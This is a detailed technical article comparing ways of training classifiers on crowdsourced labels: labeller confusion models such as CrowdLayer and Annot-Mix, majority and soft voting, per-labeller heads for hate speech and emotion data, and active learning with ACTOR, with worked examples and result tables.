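Most people who train on crowd labels want an accurate classifier and care about confusion matrices only as far as they help. The most relevant baseline for them is an ordinary network trained on the majority vote. Two recent studies include this baseline and use labels from real people. One tunes every method, and the other runs them all without tuning.

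### What a trained model provides

A trained labeller model gives its user a classifier for new examples and a prediction of the label that each person would give. It also yields an estimate of each person's accuracy, which a project can use to find careless workers or to decide which examples need another label. For a model with confusion matrices, the estimated probability that person $j$ labels example $x$ correctly is

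$$\sum_c p_c(x)\,\Theta^{(j)}_{cc}$$

Suppose the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.7, and the labeller is right on 90% of class 1 and 80% of class 2. The estimate is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87.

CrowdLayer's weights are not probabilities, so Herde and colleagues score labellers indirectly. They multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the predicted probability that the person gives that label, and add up the products. The score therefore mixes the person's accuracy with the classifier's uncertainty. If the classifier's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and the model predicts the same probabilities for a flawless labeller, that labeller scores only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. These scores can help to compare people who labelled the same examples, but they don't measure how often each person is wrong.

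### Choosing settings without clean labels

Researchers usually choose settings that a network does not learn in training, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, by trying several combinations and keeping the one that does best on validation examples with correct labels. A project with only crowd labels has no such examples. Herde and colleagues list 15 earlier comparisons of labeller models and find none that systematically chose settings with crowd labels alone. Many used default settings, and others tuned on correct labels that a typical user would not have.

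Wrong labels can still identify good settings if the errors are scattered. Suppose a share $e$ of the validation labels is wrong, the errors are spread evenly over the other $K-1$ classes, and they are unrelated to the classifier's own errors. A classifier with true accuracy $a$ then agrees with the labels on a share

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)\frac{e}{K-1}$$

With two classes and 20% wrong labels, a classifier that is right 90% of the time scores 74% against those labels, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, but the better classifier still scores higher. Systematic errors are more dangerous because, if most workers call a certain kind of street "inside city", settings that reproduce the mistake will score higher than settings that avoid it.

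In their experiments, Herde and colleagues compare several ways of scoring a combination of settings on held-out crowd labels:

- Compare the classifier's predictions with the majority vote.
- Compare them with a weighted vote, in which people with a higher estimated accuracy count for more. A variant also gives more weight to examples with many trusted labels.
- Compare the predicted label of each person with the label that person gave, either counting all labels equally or discounting people who seem unreliable.
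- Rank the combinations by each of these scores and choose the one with the best average rank.

Comparing individual labels uses all the data, but models can score the same while dividing the errors differently between the classifier and the labellers. Scores that rely on estimated accuracies have a related weakness, because errors in a model's estimates of the labellers' accuracy also distort the estimate of its own accuracy.

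### Thirteen methods on 35 sets of labels

The first version of the study, from April 2025, covers 13 methods. Two infer the labels before training, one by majority vote and the other with Dawid and Skene's method. The other 11 train the classifier and the labeller model together. For each method and dataset, Herde and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings with five-fold cross-validation and trained the chosen one from five random starting points. This took 116,025 training runs in total.

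The 35 datasets are seven versions each of only five collections: music clips, street scenes from LabelMe, look-alike animals from *dopanim*, Reuters news stories and film reviews. For each collection, one version keeps all the labels, three keep a random selection, and three keep the worst labels, with a wrong label for every example that has one. The majority vote is wrong on 11% of the examples in the easiest version and 87% in the hardest.

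Majority voting ranked last on average, whichever way Herde and colleagues chose the settings. Three methods ranked consistently well: the confusion layers with the penalty on $F$, Nguyen and colleagues' model with exceptional examples, and Annot-Mix. Every method did badly with its default settings. Choosing settings by average rank on crowd labels came fairly close to choosing them with true labels, and even choosing them by a plain vote on the validation labels was much better than keeping the defaults.

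The ranking of the methods also depends on their settings. On the Reuters stories with all their labels, tuning moves CrowdLayer from first place to fifth and MaDL from ninth to first. This tuning used clean labels, so the results don't show how the methods would rank for a user who has only crowd labels.

An average rank doesn't show how large the differences are, and 15 of the 35 datasets consist of deliberately bad labels, on which voting is bound to do poorly. The table gives test error rates in percent for three datasets. "Tuned" means that the settings were chosen using a vote on the validation labels, or a weighted vote for the labeller models.

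| Training labels | Wrong labels | Vote, default settings | Vote, tuned | CrowdLayer, tuned | Annot-Mix, tuned | True labels, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, two worst labels per clip | 72.5 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 18.8 |
| Music, one random label per clip | 47.1 | 40.1 | 39.2 | 38.7 | 33.3 | 18.7 |
| Film reviews, all labels (5.5 per review) | 20.9 | 17.9 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 14.7 | 15.2 |

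The labeller models cut the error by 20 points or more on the worst music labels, but a sensible project would not collect labels like these. With one random label per clip, CrowdLayer gains half a point and Annot-Mix gains six. On the film reviews, all the tuned methods are within about half a point of each other, and training on the majority vote works as well as training on the true labels.

Tuning the ordinary network can reduce error more than modelling the labellers. When the network was trained on one random label per film review, tuning lowered its error from 22.9% to 16.1%. Tuned CrowdLayer reached 15.6%, and training on the true labels gave 15.2%. Against an untuned baseline, any tuned labeller model would have looked about seven percentage points better than voting.

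Tuning with a bad criterion can also be worse than not tuning. On the music clips with one label each, CrowdLayer had an error of 41.6% with its default settings, 38.7% with settings chosen by a vote, and 49.7% with settings chosen by a criterion based on estimated accuracies.

### Annot-Mix

Annot-Mix, which Herde and three colleagues published in 2024, combines labeller-specific confusion matrices with a general training technique called mixup. Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two examples and their labels. The network rarely receives the same input twice, which makes wrong labels harder to memorise.

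Annot-Mix averages the labellers as well. Let $a_j$ represent labeller $j$ as a list with a 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. For two labelled examples and a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the network trains on

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2 \qquad \tilde a = \lambda a_j + (1-\lambda)a_k \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2$$

If person A labelled one picture "truck", person B labelled another "ship", and $\lambda$ is 0.7, the input is a blend of the two pictures. The model has to predict how a labeller who is 70% A and 30% B would label it, and the target is 0.7 "truck" and 0.3 "ship".

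Part of Annot-Mix's lead may come from mixup rather than from modelling labellers, because mixup also helps ordinary classifiers and neither study includes a network trained on the majority vote with mixup. The results on music clips with one label each give a rough idea of how much. On them, MaDL, which models labellers without mixup, had an error of 36.3%, about halfway between the majority vote and Annot-Mix.

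### Six datasets without tuning

Wullschleger and colleagues trained each method ten times on six datasets, using different random seeds but without tuning hyperparameters. They held out 10% of the crowd-labelled examples for validation. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score, weighted by class size, and then the calibration error, both in percent. The calibration error is the average gap between the probability a classifier assigns to a class and how often that class is correct. "Soft vote" means training on soft labels.

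| Dataset | Labels per example | Majority vote | Soft vote | CrowdLayer | Annot-Mix | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dopanim* | 5.0 | 79.8 / 1.5 | 79.0 / 2.4 | 70.8 / 3.2 | 81.4 / 2.7 | 90.9 / 0.6 |
| Music genres | 4.2 | 63.5 / 4.7 | 66.3 / 5.8 | 64.9 / 6.0 | 69.5 / 3.9 | 78.3 / 3.2 |
| Film reviews | 5.6 | 68.8 / 4.2 | 70.7 / 4.0 | 70.5 / 15.9 | 71.4 / 8.0 | 69.7 / 3.5 |
| Sentence pairs | 10.0 | 68.2 / 10.6 | 69.1 / 9.2 | 68.7 / 16.3 | 69.1 / 9.8 | 67.7 / 8.8 |
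| CIFAR10H | 51.4 | 88.5 / 0.9 | 90.9 / 0.9 | 83.7 / 2.3 | 91.8 / 1.5 | 88.9 / 0.9 |
| CIFAR10N | 3.0 | 91.4 / 1.3 | 92.1 / 3.2 | 91.7 / 1.3 | 93.1 / 2.3 | 93.3 / 0.6 |

Annot-Mix has the best F1 overall and beats the majority vote on every dataset. CrowdLayer gains less than two points wherever it beats the majority vote, but loses nine points on *dopanim* and almost five on CIFAR10H. It also scores below the soft vote on all six datasets, sometimes only slightly, even though the soft vote does not use information about who gave which label.

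The loss on *dopanim* is surprising, since people regularly confuse look-alike animals and each of the 20 labellers gave about 2,600 labels, plenty to estimate a confusion matrix. The standard error of four points implies a standard deviation of about 13 points across the ten runs, so some of them must have gone badly wrong.

The learning rate may explain CrowdLayer's failure on *dopanim*. It was 0.00002, and training lasted about 3,000 steps. The type of optimiser used moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. If CrowdLayer's matrices had the same learning rate as the rest of the network, their entries could have moved no more than about 0.06 from the identity, so the labeller layers would have learned almost nothing. At the identity, CrowdLayer cannot give any label a probability above 0.16 in a 15-class task, so the classifier would have trained on a very flat loss.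 The learning rate for the music clips was 500 times higher, and CrowdLayer beat the majority vote there. If this explanation is right, the settings caused the failure on *dopanim*, whereas lack of identifiability was the more likely cause of CrowdLayer's poor results with five weak simulated labellers.

### Significance, calibration and memorised labels

Wullschleger and colleagues tested whether each method's advantage over the majority vote was larger than the variation between runs. They paired each method's runs with the majority-vote runs that used the same random seed, took the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores, and averaged it over all runs and datasets. Then they randomly flipped the signs of the log ratios 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce an average as large, and corrected for the number of methods.

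No method significantly beat the majority vote on both F1 and calibration. The significance test accounts only for randomness in training, so a significant result means that the advantage would probably recur if someone repeated the runs on these six datasets. It doesn't show that the advantage would carry over to other datasets.

CrowdLayer's calibration is worst relative to majority voting on the film reviews, where its calibration error is almost four times as large even though its F1 is higher. This plausibly results from its design, because its loss doesn't determine how confident the shared classifier should be. The error may not matter to a user who only needs the most likely class, but anyone who acts on the probabilities, for example by sending uncertain cases to an expert, should check them first.

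The only method that improved both averages was one of Wullschleger and colleagues' own, and its gain in calibration was not significant. It is based on item response theory, a statistical approach used to analyse exams. In the simplest version, labeller $j$ is right on example $i$ with probability $\sigma(\theta_j - \beta_i)$, where $\theta_j$ is the labeller's ability, $\beta_i$ is the example's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A labeller whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and one whose ability is one point higher than the difficulty is right 73% of the time. The method adds a confusion pattern for each labeller and trains the network only on examples no harder than it can currently handle.

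Labeller models might outperform majority voting if they memorise fewer wrong labels. Wullschleger and colleagues tested this on the music clips and the sentence pairs. For 10% of the training examples, they shifted every person's label by the same number of classes, so that a correct label became a particular wrong one. They measured how closely each trained network reproduced the false labels and how well it did on clean test data. Only the method that trains on gradually harder examples both memorised less than the majority vote and did better on the test data, but the improvement was not significant.

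The test is hard for labeller models because everybody's label on an example changes in the same way. The labellers still agree as much as before, and no individual stands out as unreliable. Random errors by one person would give a labeller model more information.

### When there is something to gain

Better training labels can improve a network's results by at most the gap between training on the majority vote and training on the true labels. In Wullschleger and colleagues' results, this gap is 14.8 points for music and 11.1 for *dopanim*, but less than two points for CIFAR10N and less than one for the film reviews and CIFAR10H. On the sentence pairs, the network trained on the true labels did slightly worse than the one trained on the vote.

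On CIFAR10H, where about 51 people labelled each picture, the majority vote is right 99.2% of the time. Annot-Mix still beats training on that vote by 3.3 points. It also beats training on the true labels, so its advantage there can't come from correcting mistakes. The soft vote accounts for 2.4 of those points. It shows when a picture looks a little like another class, which a single correct label omits.

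On the film reviews, the network limited accuracy more than the crowd labels did. Even trained on the true labels, it scored 69.7, while the stronger pretrained language model in Herde and colleagues' study classified about 85% of such reviews correctly.

Where majority voting leaves room for improvement, differences in skill are the easiest thing to exploit. Music labellers were right on 73% of the clips on average, with a standard deviation of 24 points. Giving more weight to labellers who agreed more with the consensus raised the F1 of the inferred labels from 69.4 to 79.6. In CIFAR10N the standard deviation was only six points, and the same weighting made no difference.

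Modelling systematic confusions between classes requires a full confusion matrix, which Dawid and Skene's method estimates for each labeller. On *dopanim*, the weighted vote improved the inferred labels only from 81.2 to 82.3, while Dawid and Skene's method reached 84.3. An ordinary network trained on the Dawid and Skene labels scored 81.9, slightly more than Annot-Mix. On the full music labels in Herde and colleagues' study, this two-step approach did about as well as tuned CrowdLayer, and both had an error of roughly 31%. The two-step approach is a strong alternative when examples have several labels each, and it needs no special network.

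To simulate careless labellers, Wullschleger and colleagues replaced all the labels of some *dopanim* labellers, up to half of the group, with random ones. The more labellers they did this to, the more the labels inferred by the labeller models outperformed majority voting. Dawid and Skene's method did better than the models based on item response theory when there were few careless labellers, but worse when there were many.

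Labeller models also need enough data to learn who is reliable. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* compares CrowdLayer and the majority vote on the same pretrained network, using very few LabelMe pictures. With one picture per class, CrowdLayer classified 32.9% of the test pictures correctly and the majority vote 38.1%. With three per class, their accuracy was almost equal, and with five, CrowdLayer's was 1.6 points higher.

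Agreement between labellers is also less informative if they all start from the same suggestion. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) describes a large collection of Indian traffic images in which people corrected pre-filled class labels. Models trained on the majority vote did better than models trained on labels from STAPLE, a method that estimates each person's reliability along with the true label. Labellers changed the suggested class in only about 7% of the annotations. Someone who accepts every suggestion without looking would agree with most colleagues and appear reliable, which may be why estimating reliability did not help.

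### Cost and software

The labeller layers are small. CrowdLayer adds 257,100 weights for the 2,571 labellers of CIFAR10H, compared with about 11 million in the image network. But a project has to store who gave each label, and each labeller needs to label enough examples for the model to learn their habits.

Tuning takes the most compute. The search by Herde and colleagues takes 255 training runs for each method and dataset. They made it feasible by leaving the pretrained image and text encoders unchanged, computing the features once and training only small networks on top. Wullschleger and colleagues, who retrained whole encoders for most of their datasets, skipped tuning because it required too much compute. A fair comparison must also tune the ordinary network, so a team with limited compute might do better to tune that network first.

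Of the several Python packages that provide the methods, the most complete for training is maml (multi-annotator machine learning), from Herde's group at the University of Kassel. Wullschleger and colleagues used it for CrowdLayer, CoNAL and Annot-Mix, and its repository includes the code for the search over settings. Crowd-Kit infers labels before training, using majority votes, weighted votes, Dawid and Skene's method and others. Peerannot, a library for crowdsourced image datasets, supports both approaches, and its `aggregate-deep` command trains a classifier directly on the crowd's labels.

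## Hate speech and emotion: one head per labeller where no single answer is right

The comparisons with majority voting so far score every classifier against correct labels. Questions such as whether a post is hateful or whether a comment expresses disgust may have no correct label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built multi-head models for such questions, in work first released as a preprint in 2021.

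### Whom the majority label leaves out

For hate speech and emotion, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues reject the assumption behind confusion layers that each text has one hidden true label, because labellers' values and experiences can make them disagree in consistent ways. A majority vote may then repeatedly overrule the same labellers.

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), the same three researchers, Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, measured how often this happens. They used Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement, to compare each person's labels with the majority label on the examples that person had labelled. In GoEmotions, which has 58,011 comments and 82 labellers, the majority label for joy agreed about equally well with most people, but for disgust, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82. In a dataset of positive and negative texts, kappa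 was below 0.3 for more than 450 of the 1,481 labellers.

A low kappa can also come from careless labelling, as Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge. And when a label is rare, kappa can be low even if two sets of labels are nearly identical. If a person and the majority each mark 10 comments in 1,000 as disgusted, with three in common, they agree on 98.6% of the comments, but kappa is only 0.29.

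Differences between social groups are harder to explain by carelessness. In the dataset of positive and negative texts, the average kappa was 0.42 for White labellers and 0.37 for Black labellers, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. But kappa had a standard deviation of about 0.26 within each racial group, five times the gap between the averages. A labeller's group is therefore a weak predictor of how often the majority overrules them, which is a reason to model individuals.

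### Three designs

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared three ways of keeping the labellers apart, all based on the language model BERT:

- The ensemble trains a separate copy of BERT for each person, using only that person's labels.
- The multi-label model has one shared BERT and a single output layer with one score per person. A sigmoid turns each score into the probability that the person says "yes".
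- The multi-task model also shares BERT but gives each person a classification head, with one score per class and a softmax.

The ensemble shares nothing between people. With 18 labellers it has about two billion parameters, and what one copy learns about slurs doesn't help the other 17. The two shared designs are much closer to each other than their names suggest. In a yes-or-no task, the softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between the two scores:

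$$\frac{e^{a_1}}{e^{a_1}+e^{a_0}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1-a_0)}}$$

A head with 1,538 parameters can therefore represent the same predictions as a single output with 769. If the two designs perform differently, the difference must come from training, for example from the starting values or the effective step size.

### Training on three labels and voting with 18 heads

The loss skips missing labels, so a typical post in the Gab Hate Corpus, which has three labels, trains the shared encoder and only three of the 18 heads.

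Suppose two people called a post hateful and one called it harmless, and each of their heads gives "hateful" a probability of 0.6. The gradients at the three scores are −0.4, −0.4 and 0.6. If the heads had identical weights, the encoder would receive the sum, −0.2, the same as it would from three copies of the post with a soft label of two thirds. The multi-task model therefore differs from soft-label training only to the extent that its heads differ from each other.

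At test time every head predicts a label, including the heads of people who never saw the post, and the model's answer is the majority of these predictions. The label it has to match usually comes from only three people, which limits the score of even a perfect model. Suppose 7 of 18 people would call a post hateful. Perfect heads would predict "not hateful" by 11 to 7. But if three of the 18, chosen at random, label the post, at least two of them will call it hateful about 33% of the time, and the perfect model's answer is then marked wrong.

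### Results on the Gab Hate Corpus

The multi-task model had an F1 score of 59.5 on the majority labels, compared with 57.3 for a BERT classifier trained on those labels directly. The separate heads added little training time, which rose from 20.5 to 22.3 minutes.

The multi-task model scored an F1 of 63.2 against the individual labels. This doesn't mean that individuals are easier to predict than the majority, because F1 tends to be higher when the positive class is more common. About 9% of the majority labels are "hateful", according to the counts in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), compared with about 15% of the individual labels, according to *ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023). A classifier that labelled everything hateful would score 17 on the majority labels and 26 on the individual ones.

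Gab is a favourable case for separate heads. It has 86,529 labels from 18 people, an average of about 4,800 each.

### Mixed results with 82 labellers

On the harder GoEmotions dataset, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues treated six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) as separate yes-or-no tasks. The heads improved on the majority-vote baseline for some emotions and only matched it for others.

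The average labeller provided about 2,600 labels, but Belay and colleagues report that individual contributions range from 3 to about 4,800. If a rare emotion appears in 2% of comments, even the average labeller has only about 50 positive examples of it.

The vote at test time also gives a head trained on three labels as much weight as one trained on thousands. A head with hardly any positive examples will probably output "no" for every comment. If 20 of the 82 heads did this, a comment would need "yes" votes from 42 of the other 62, or 68%, to be labelled as disgusted. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tried removing people with few labels, which keeps such heads out of the vote but excludes some of the views the model was meant to keep. Other designs replace the separate heads and need fewer labels per person.

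### Later comparisons of the designs

Belay and colleagues compared the same three designs on the English data from Gab and GoEmotions and on datasets in African languages. They also tried giving one output to each group of labellers. To form the groups, they measured how well each pair of labellers agreed on the examples both had labelled, then clustered those who agreed, usually into three groups. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of the classes, against the majority label.

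| Design | Gab, one output per person | Gab, one per cluster | GoEmotions, one output per person | GoEmotions, one per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 68.5 | 69.5 | 46.9 | 60.4 |
| Multi-label | 68.9 | 68.6 | 55.5 | 50.9 |
| Multi-task | 71.9 | 73.6 | 45.2 | 50.1 |

On Gab, clustering made little difference, as expected when each person has thousands of labels. On GoEmotions, it helped the ensemble and the multi-task model but hurt the multi-label one. Some of the scores for individual labellers come from earlier publications, including the GoEmotions ensemble score from Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, so other changes in the set-up may explain part of the difference. Across all the datasets, the multi-task design came first on 18, the multi-label design on 14, the ensemble on four and the majority vote on three, with clusters used where there were more labellers than labels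 per example.

The majority-vote baseline in this comparison is suspiciously weak. It scored 47.4 on Gab, where a classifier that never predicts hate would score about 47.5, the average of an F1 of 95 on the harmless posts and 0 on the hateful ones. On sentiment in Mozambican Portuguese, the baseline scored 26.5, the same as always answering "neutral". The baseline seems to have learned only to predict the most common class on these datasets, so the large gains over it are poor evidence that modelling labellers helps.

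In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) found hardly any gain over a working baseline. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, the same three native speakers labelled every comment as sexist or not, so no head was short of data. The table shows macro-F1 on the combined test set for two Arabic language models.

| Training method | MARBERT | AraBERT |
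|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 75.9 | 77.1 |
| Soft labels | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| One head per labeller | 77.0 | 77.7 |

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared the heads and soft labels with the majority vote in every test setting, and none of the 16 differences in macro-F1 was statistically clear. Soft labels did about as well as the heads, which suggests that any small gain didn't depend on knowing who gave which label. However, each dialect had only three labellers, so there was less to learn from their differences than on Gab. For predicting the majority label, the heads appear to do no harm and sometimes do slightly better.

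### The variance of the votes as a measure of uncertainty

The heads also provide an estimate of how much people will disagree about a new post. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues code each head's vote as 1 for "hateful" and 0 for "not hateful" and compute the variance. If a share $v$ of the heads votes "hateful", the mean is $v$, and the variance is

$$v(1-v)^2 + (1-v)v^2 = v(1-v)$$

With 7 of the 18 heads voting "hateful", this is 7/18 × 11/18 = 77/324, or about 0.24. The maximum is 0.25, for a vote of nine to nine, and a unanimous vote gives 0.

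A single classifier can also estimate its uncertainty, usually from how close its softmax probability is to one half. That probability may be close to one half because people disagree or because the network has seen few similar posts. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that the variance of the heads' votes correlates better with the labellers' disagreement than these estimates do.

Even perfect heads would not produce a perfect correlation, because most posts on Gab have only three labels, so their observed variance is either 0 or 2/9. If 7 of the 18 labellers would call a post hateful, three chosen at random will still all agree about 25% of the time, and the post then counts as undisputed. A low correlation can therefore be partly due to the small number of labels per post.

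The measure has its own blind spot, since it converts each head's probability into a vote before computing the variance. If all 18 heads give "hateful" a probability of 0.45, they all vote "not hateful" and the variance is 0, although each head treats its labeller's answer as close to a coin toss. Working with the probabilities avoids this. Let $p_j$ be the probability from head $j$ and $\bar p$ the average over the $H$ heads. Then

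$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j) + \frac{1}{H}\sum_j (p_j - \bar p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty about each person's answer, and the second is the difference between people. For the 18 heads at 0.45, the total is 0.25, all of it in the first term. If 7 heads gave 0.95 and the other 11 gave 0.05, the total would be 0.24, with 0.05 in the first term and 0.19 in the second. A single output trained on soft labels can estimate the total but cannot split it into these two terms.

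### Using the measure to avoid errors

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest using the variance to decide when a model should not make a prediction, for example when a moderation system should pass a post to a person. This makes sense if errors are concentrated on disputed posts, as they are in the Arabic data. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested a commercial language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and two encoders trained on the majority vote. These models were wrong on 30 to 45% of the comments that had divided the labellers and on 9 to 23% of the others.

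But those figures come from sorting the comments by how much the labellers actually disagreed, which a system in use has to predict. Bazaid and Zubiaga used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well their models predict it. Here, that area is the probability that a disputed comment gets a higher uncertainty score, $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, than an undisputed one. The models with one head per labeller reached between 0.61 and 0.67, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.59 to 0.60. A moderation team that relied on the multi-head models' scores would miss many disputed comments and review many that nobody disputes.

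### Predicting disagreement directly

If the goal is only to find disputed posts, a network can learn to predict the variance of each post's labels directly, with a single output and no labeller identity numbers. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested such a model, and it predicted disagreement about as well as the variance of the heads' votes did.

This result weakens the case for using the heads to measure uncertainty. It is unsurprising, because the variance on a yes-or-no question depends only on the share of "yes" votes, not on who cast them.

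The Arabic results are consistent with this. Soft-label models, which learn the share of votes directly, ranked disputed comments better than the heads in four of eight comparisons, worse in three and equally well in one. The average area under the curve was 0.634 for soft labels, 0.628 for the heads and 0.619 for training on the majority vote. Bazaid and Zubiaga point out that a soft-label model's training labels show explicitly which comments people disputed, whereas a multi-head model represents disagreement only as differences between heads. In their experiments, the heads tended to agree.

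A direct model still needs a classifier to predict the label, because the variance is 0.24 whether 7 or 11 of 18 people say "hateful". The multi-task model conveniently provides both the answer and the uncertainty after a single training run, but so does a soft-label model.

Only the individual outputs predict who will disagree. Suppose five of the 18 labellers belong to the group a post attacks. If their five heads and two others predict "hateful", the model still answers "not hateful", by 11 to 7. A platform that cares most about the people under attack could count those five heads separately. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a model for this purpose, though it predicts individual ratings from information about the labellers instead of using separate heads. It also predicts which group a text targets, and combines both predictions to estimate how members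 of that group would rate the text. Compared with their baseline, it was 22% better at predicting individual ratings and 33% better at predicting the variance among labellers.

Users lose this advantage if they pool the heads with equal weights, since that can obscure the minority's predictions, as *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) notes about a similar model. The advantage also depends on each head reproducing its labeller's judgements, and a good estimate of the total variance is not enough to establish this.

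### ACTOR: choosing what to label and whom to ask

Separate heads are also useful while a project is still collecting labels. In active learning, a model trains on a few labels, selects the examples that would improve it most, and trains again once people have labelled them. ACTOR, by Wang and Plank, applies this to a multi-head BERT model. Because each head represents one labeller, the system can choose who labels an example as well as which example to label.

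Wang and Plank tested five selection rules. Several use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has probability 1, to 0.69, when both are equally probable.

1. Random selection picks pairs of an example and a labeller at random and serves as the baseline.
2. Individual entropy picks the pair for which the labeller's head is least certain, $H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$.
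3. Group entropy normalises the scores of all heads, adds them up, applies a softmax and picks the example for which the result has the highest entropy.
4. Vote variance picks the example with the highest $v(1-v)$.
5. The mixture adds individual and group entropy.

The rules can give very different values, as the table shows for three made-up posts and four heads. For simplicity, the group entropy here adds the scores without normalising them.

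| Probability of "hateful" from the four heads | Individual entropy | Group entropy | Vote variance | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.20 |

Vote variance and group entropy select the first post, where the heads predict a clear split. Individual entropy and the mixture select the second, where the model can't predict any labeller's answer. None of the rules gives the third post much priority.

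Group entropy and vote variance can be used to select which post to label, but not who should label it. Wang and Plank tried both asking every available labeller and asking just one at random. With six labellers and a budget of 60 labels, the first option covers ten posts and the second covers 60. Asking everyone generally worked better in preliminary tests, so they used it in the main experiments.

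### What ACTOR saves

Wang and Plank simulated the process on two datasets that people had already labelled, revealing labels only when a rule selected them. One was the Gab Hate Corpus. The other, HS-Brexit, has 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, and the same six people labelled every tweet.

Wang and Plank first compared the heads, using random selection, with ordinary classifiers that used either random selection or one of three established active-learning methods. The multi-head model predicted the majority label about as well as the best of these. Its uncertainty estimates correlated much better with the labellers' disagreement than the ordinary classifier's did, even when that classifier was trained on all the individual labels. This seems at odds with the Arabic results, where soft labels ranked disputed comments about as well as heads did, but the measures differ. Wang and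 Plank used the ordinary classifier's softmax probability as its uncertainty and measured a linear correlation, which is lower when the estimates are on the wrong scale, even if they put the posts in the right order.

Among the selection rules, group entropy did well on both datasets, and Wang and Plank recommend it. It was the best rule for predicting the majority label on HS-Brexit. Individual entropy worked well on Gab but not on HS-Brexit, and Wang and Plank could not explain why.

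F1 on the majority label levelled off after about 25 of 90 rounds, when the model had used around 30% of the labels. In one example, using vote variance, F1 was 52.3 at that point and 55.8 after training on all the labels. Wang and Plank describe this as comparable performance with up to 70% of the labelling budget saved. But the 3.5-point gap is larger than the heads' gain over the majority vote in the original Gab experiment, so a team might not want to accept it.

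The selection rule also doesn't account for all of the 70% saving, because that figure compares early stopping with labelling everything, and random selection benefits from early stopping too. On Gab, there was no obvious difference between the five rules in F1 on the majority label, so random selection would have saved about as much. On HS-Brexit, random selection was slightly better than group entropy for estimating uncertainty.

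The size of the saving on Gab is also unclear. Wang and Plank give a batch size of 200 labels per round, but 90 such rounds would cover only about a fifth of the corpus's 86,529 labels. The numbers are consistent for HS-Brexit, where 90 rounds of 60 labels make 5,400, or about 80% of the 6,720 labels, which is a plausible share for training.

In a real project, the chosen labellers would also have to remain available until they have labelled enough data to train their heads, and the uncertainty the heads learn may not apply to a different group of people.

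### Uncertainty that more labels cannot remove

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, raise a more basic objection to choosing examples by entropy. High entropy may be the right prediction when people hold different views, but active learning normally treats it as a sign that the model lacks information. Group entropy ranks the first post in the table highest, although the heads are already confident about how each of the four people would label it. If the heads are right, asking those people will confirm the split and teach the model little.

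Gruber and colleagues also note that ACTOR treats all variation between labellers as meaningful. Selecting by individual entropy could be especially wasteful if some labellers are careless. The head of someone who answers at random should learn to give probabilities near one half for every post, where entropy is highest, so the rule would keep selecting the least informative person. One remedy they discuss for active learning is to train a separate model to predict human disagreement directly, then choose examples where its entropy differs most from the classifier's. This would avoid collecting more labels for posts on which both models predict an even split.

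van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, observed the problem in practice. They used a small model trained on soft labels, without heads, so their experiments don't test ACTOR itself. On tweets that people had labelled for moral content, choosing the most uncertain examples lowered the average F1 on individual labellers early in training. The rule kept requesting more labels for tweets it had already selected, although the people who labelled them could not be reconciled.

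They also tested rules for choosing the labeller. One picks the person most inclined to give whichever label has been rarest so far, and another picks the person whose earlier examples were least like the new one. The rules helped most on DICES, a set of 990 chatbot conversations that 172 people judged for safety, with about 73 labels per conversation. Choosing uncertain conversations and the labellers least familiar with similar content gave an F1 of 63.1 with 38% fewer labels than full training, which scored 59.0. Choosing both at random used 37% fewer labels but scored only 53.2. The test sets contained just 99 conversations each, so this ten-point difference is less certain than it looks. The predicted distributions of labels were almost equally accurate.

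On two datasets with three or four labels per example, choosing the labeller made little difference. A simulation can only use labels already in the dataset, so three labels per post leave little choice of labeller. The same limit applies to ACTOR on Gab, where the best match under a selection rule might be any of 18 people, but usually only three of them labelled the post.

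## Whether the heads reproduce real disagreement

A model can predict the right amount of disagreement about a post and still get every labeller's answer wrong. Suppose labellers A and B call a post hateful, while C and D do not. The table compares their labels with four predictions, measuring disagreement by the variance $v(1-v)$, where $v$ is the share of "hateful" labels.

| Who says "hateful" | Share | Variance | Individual labels right |
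|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the truth) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4 of 4 |
| C and D | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 of 4 |
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| only A | 0.25 | 0.19 | 3 of 4 |
| A, B and C | 0.75 | 0.19 | 3 of 4 |

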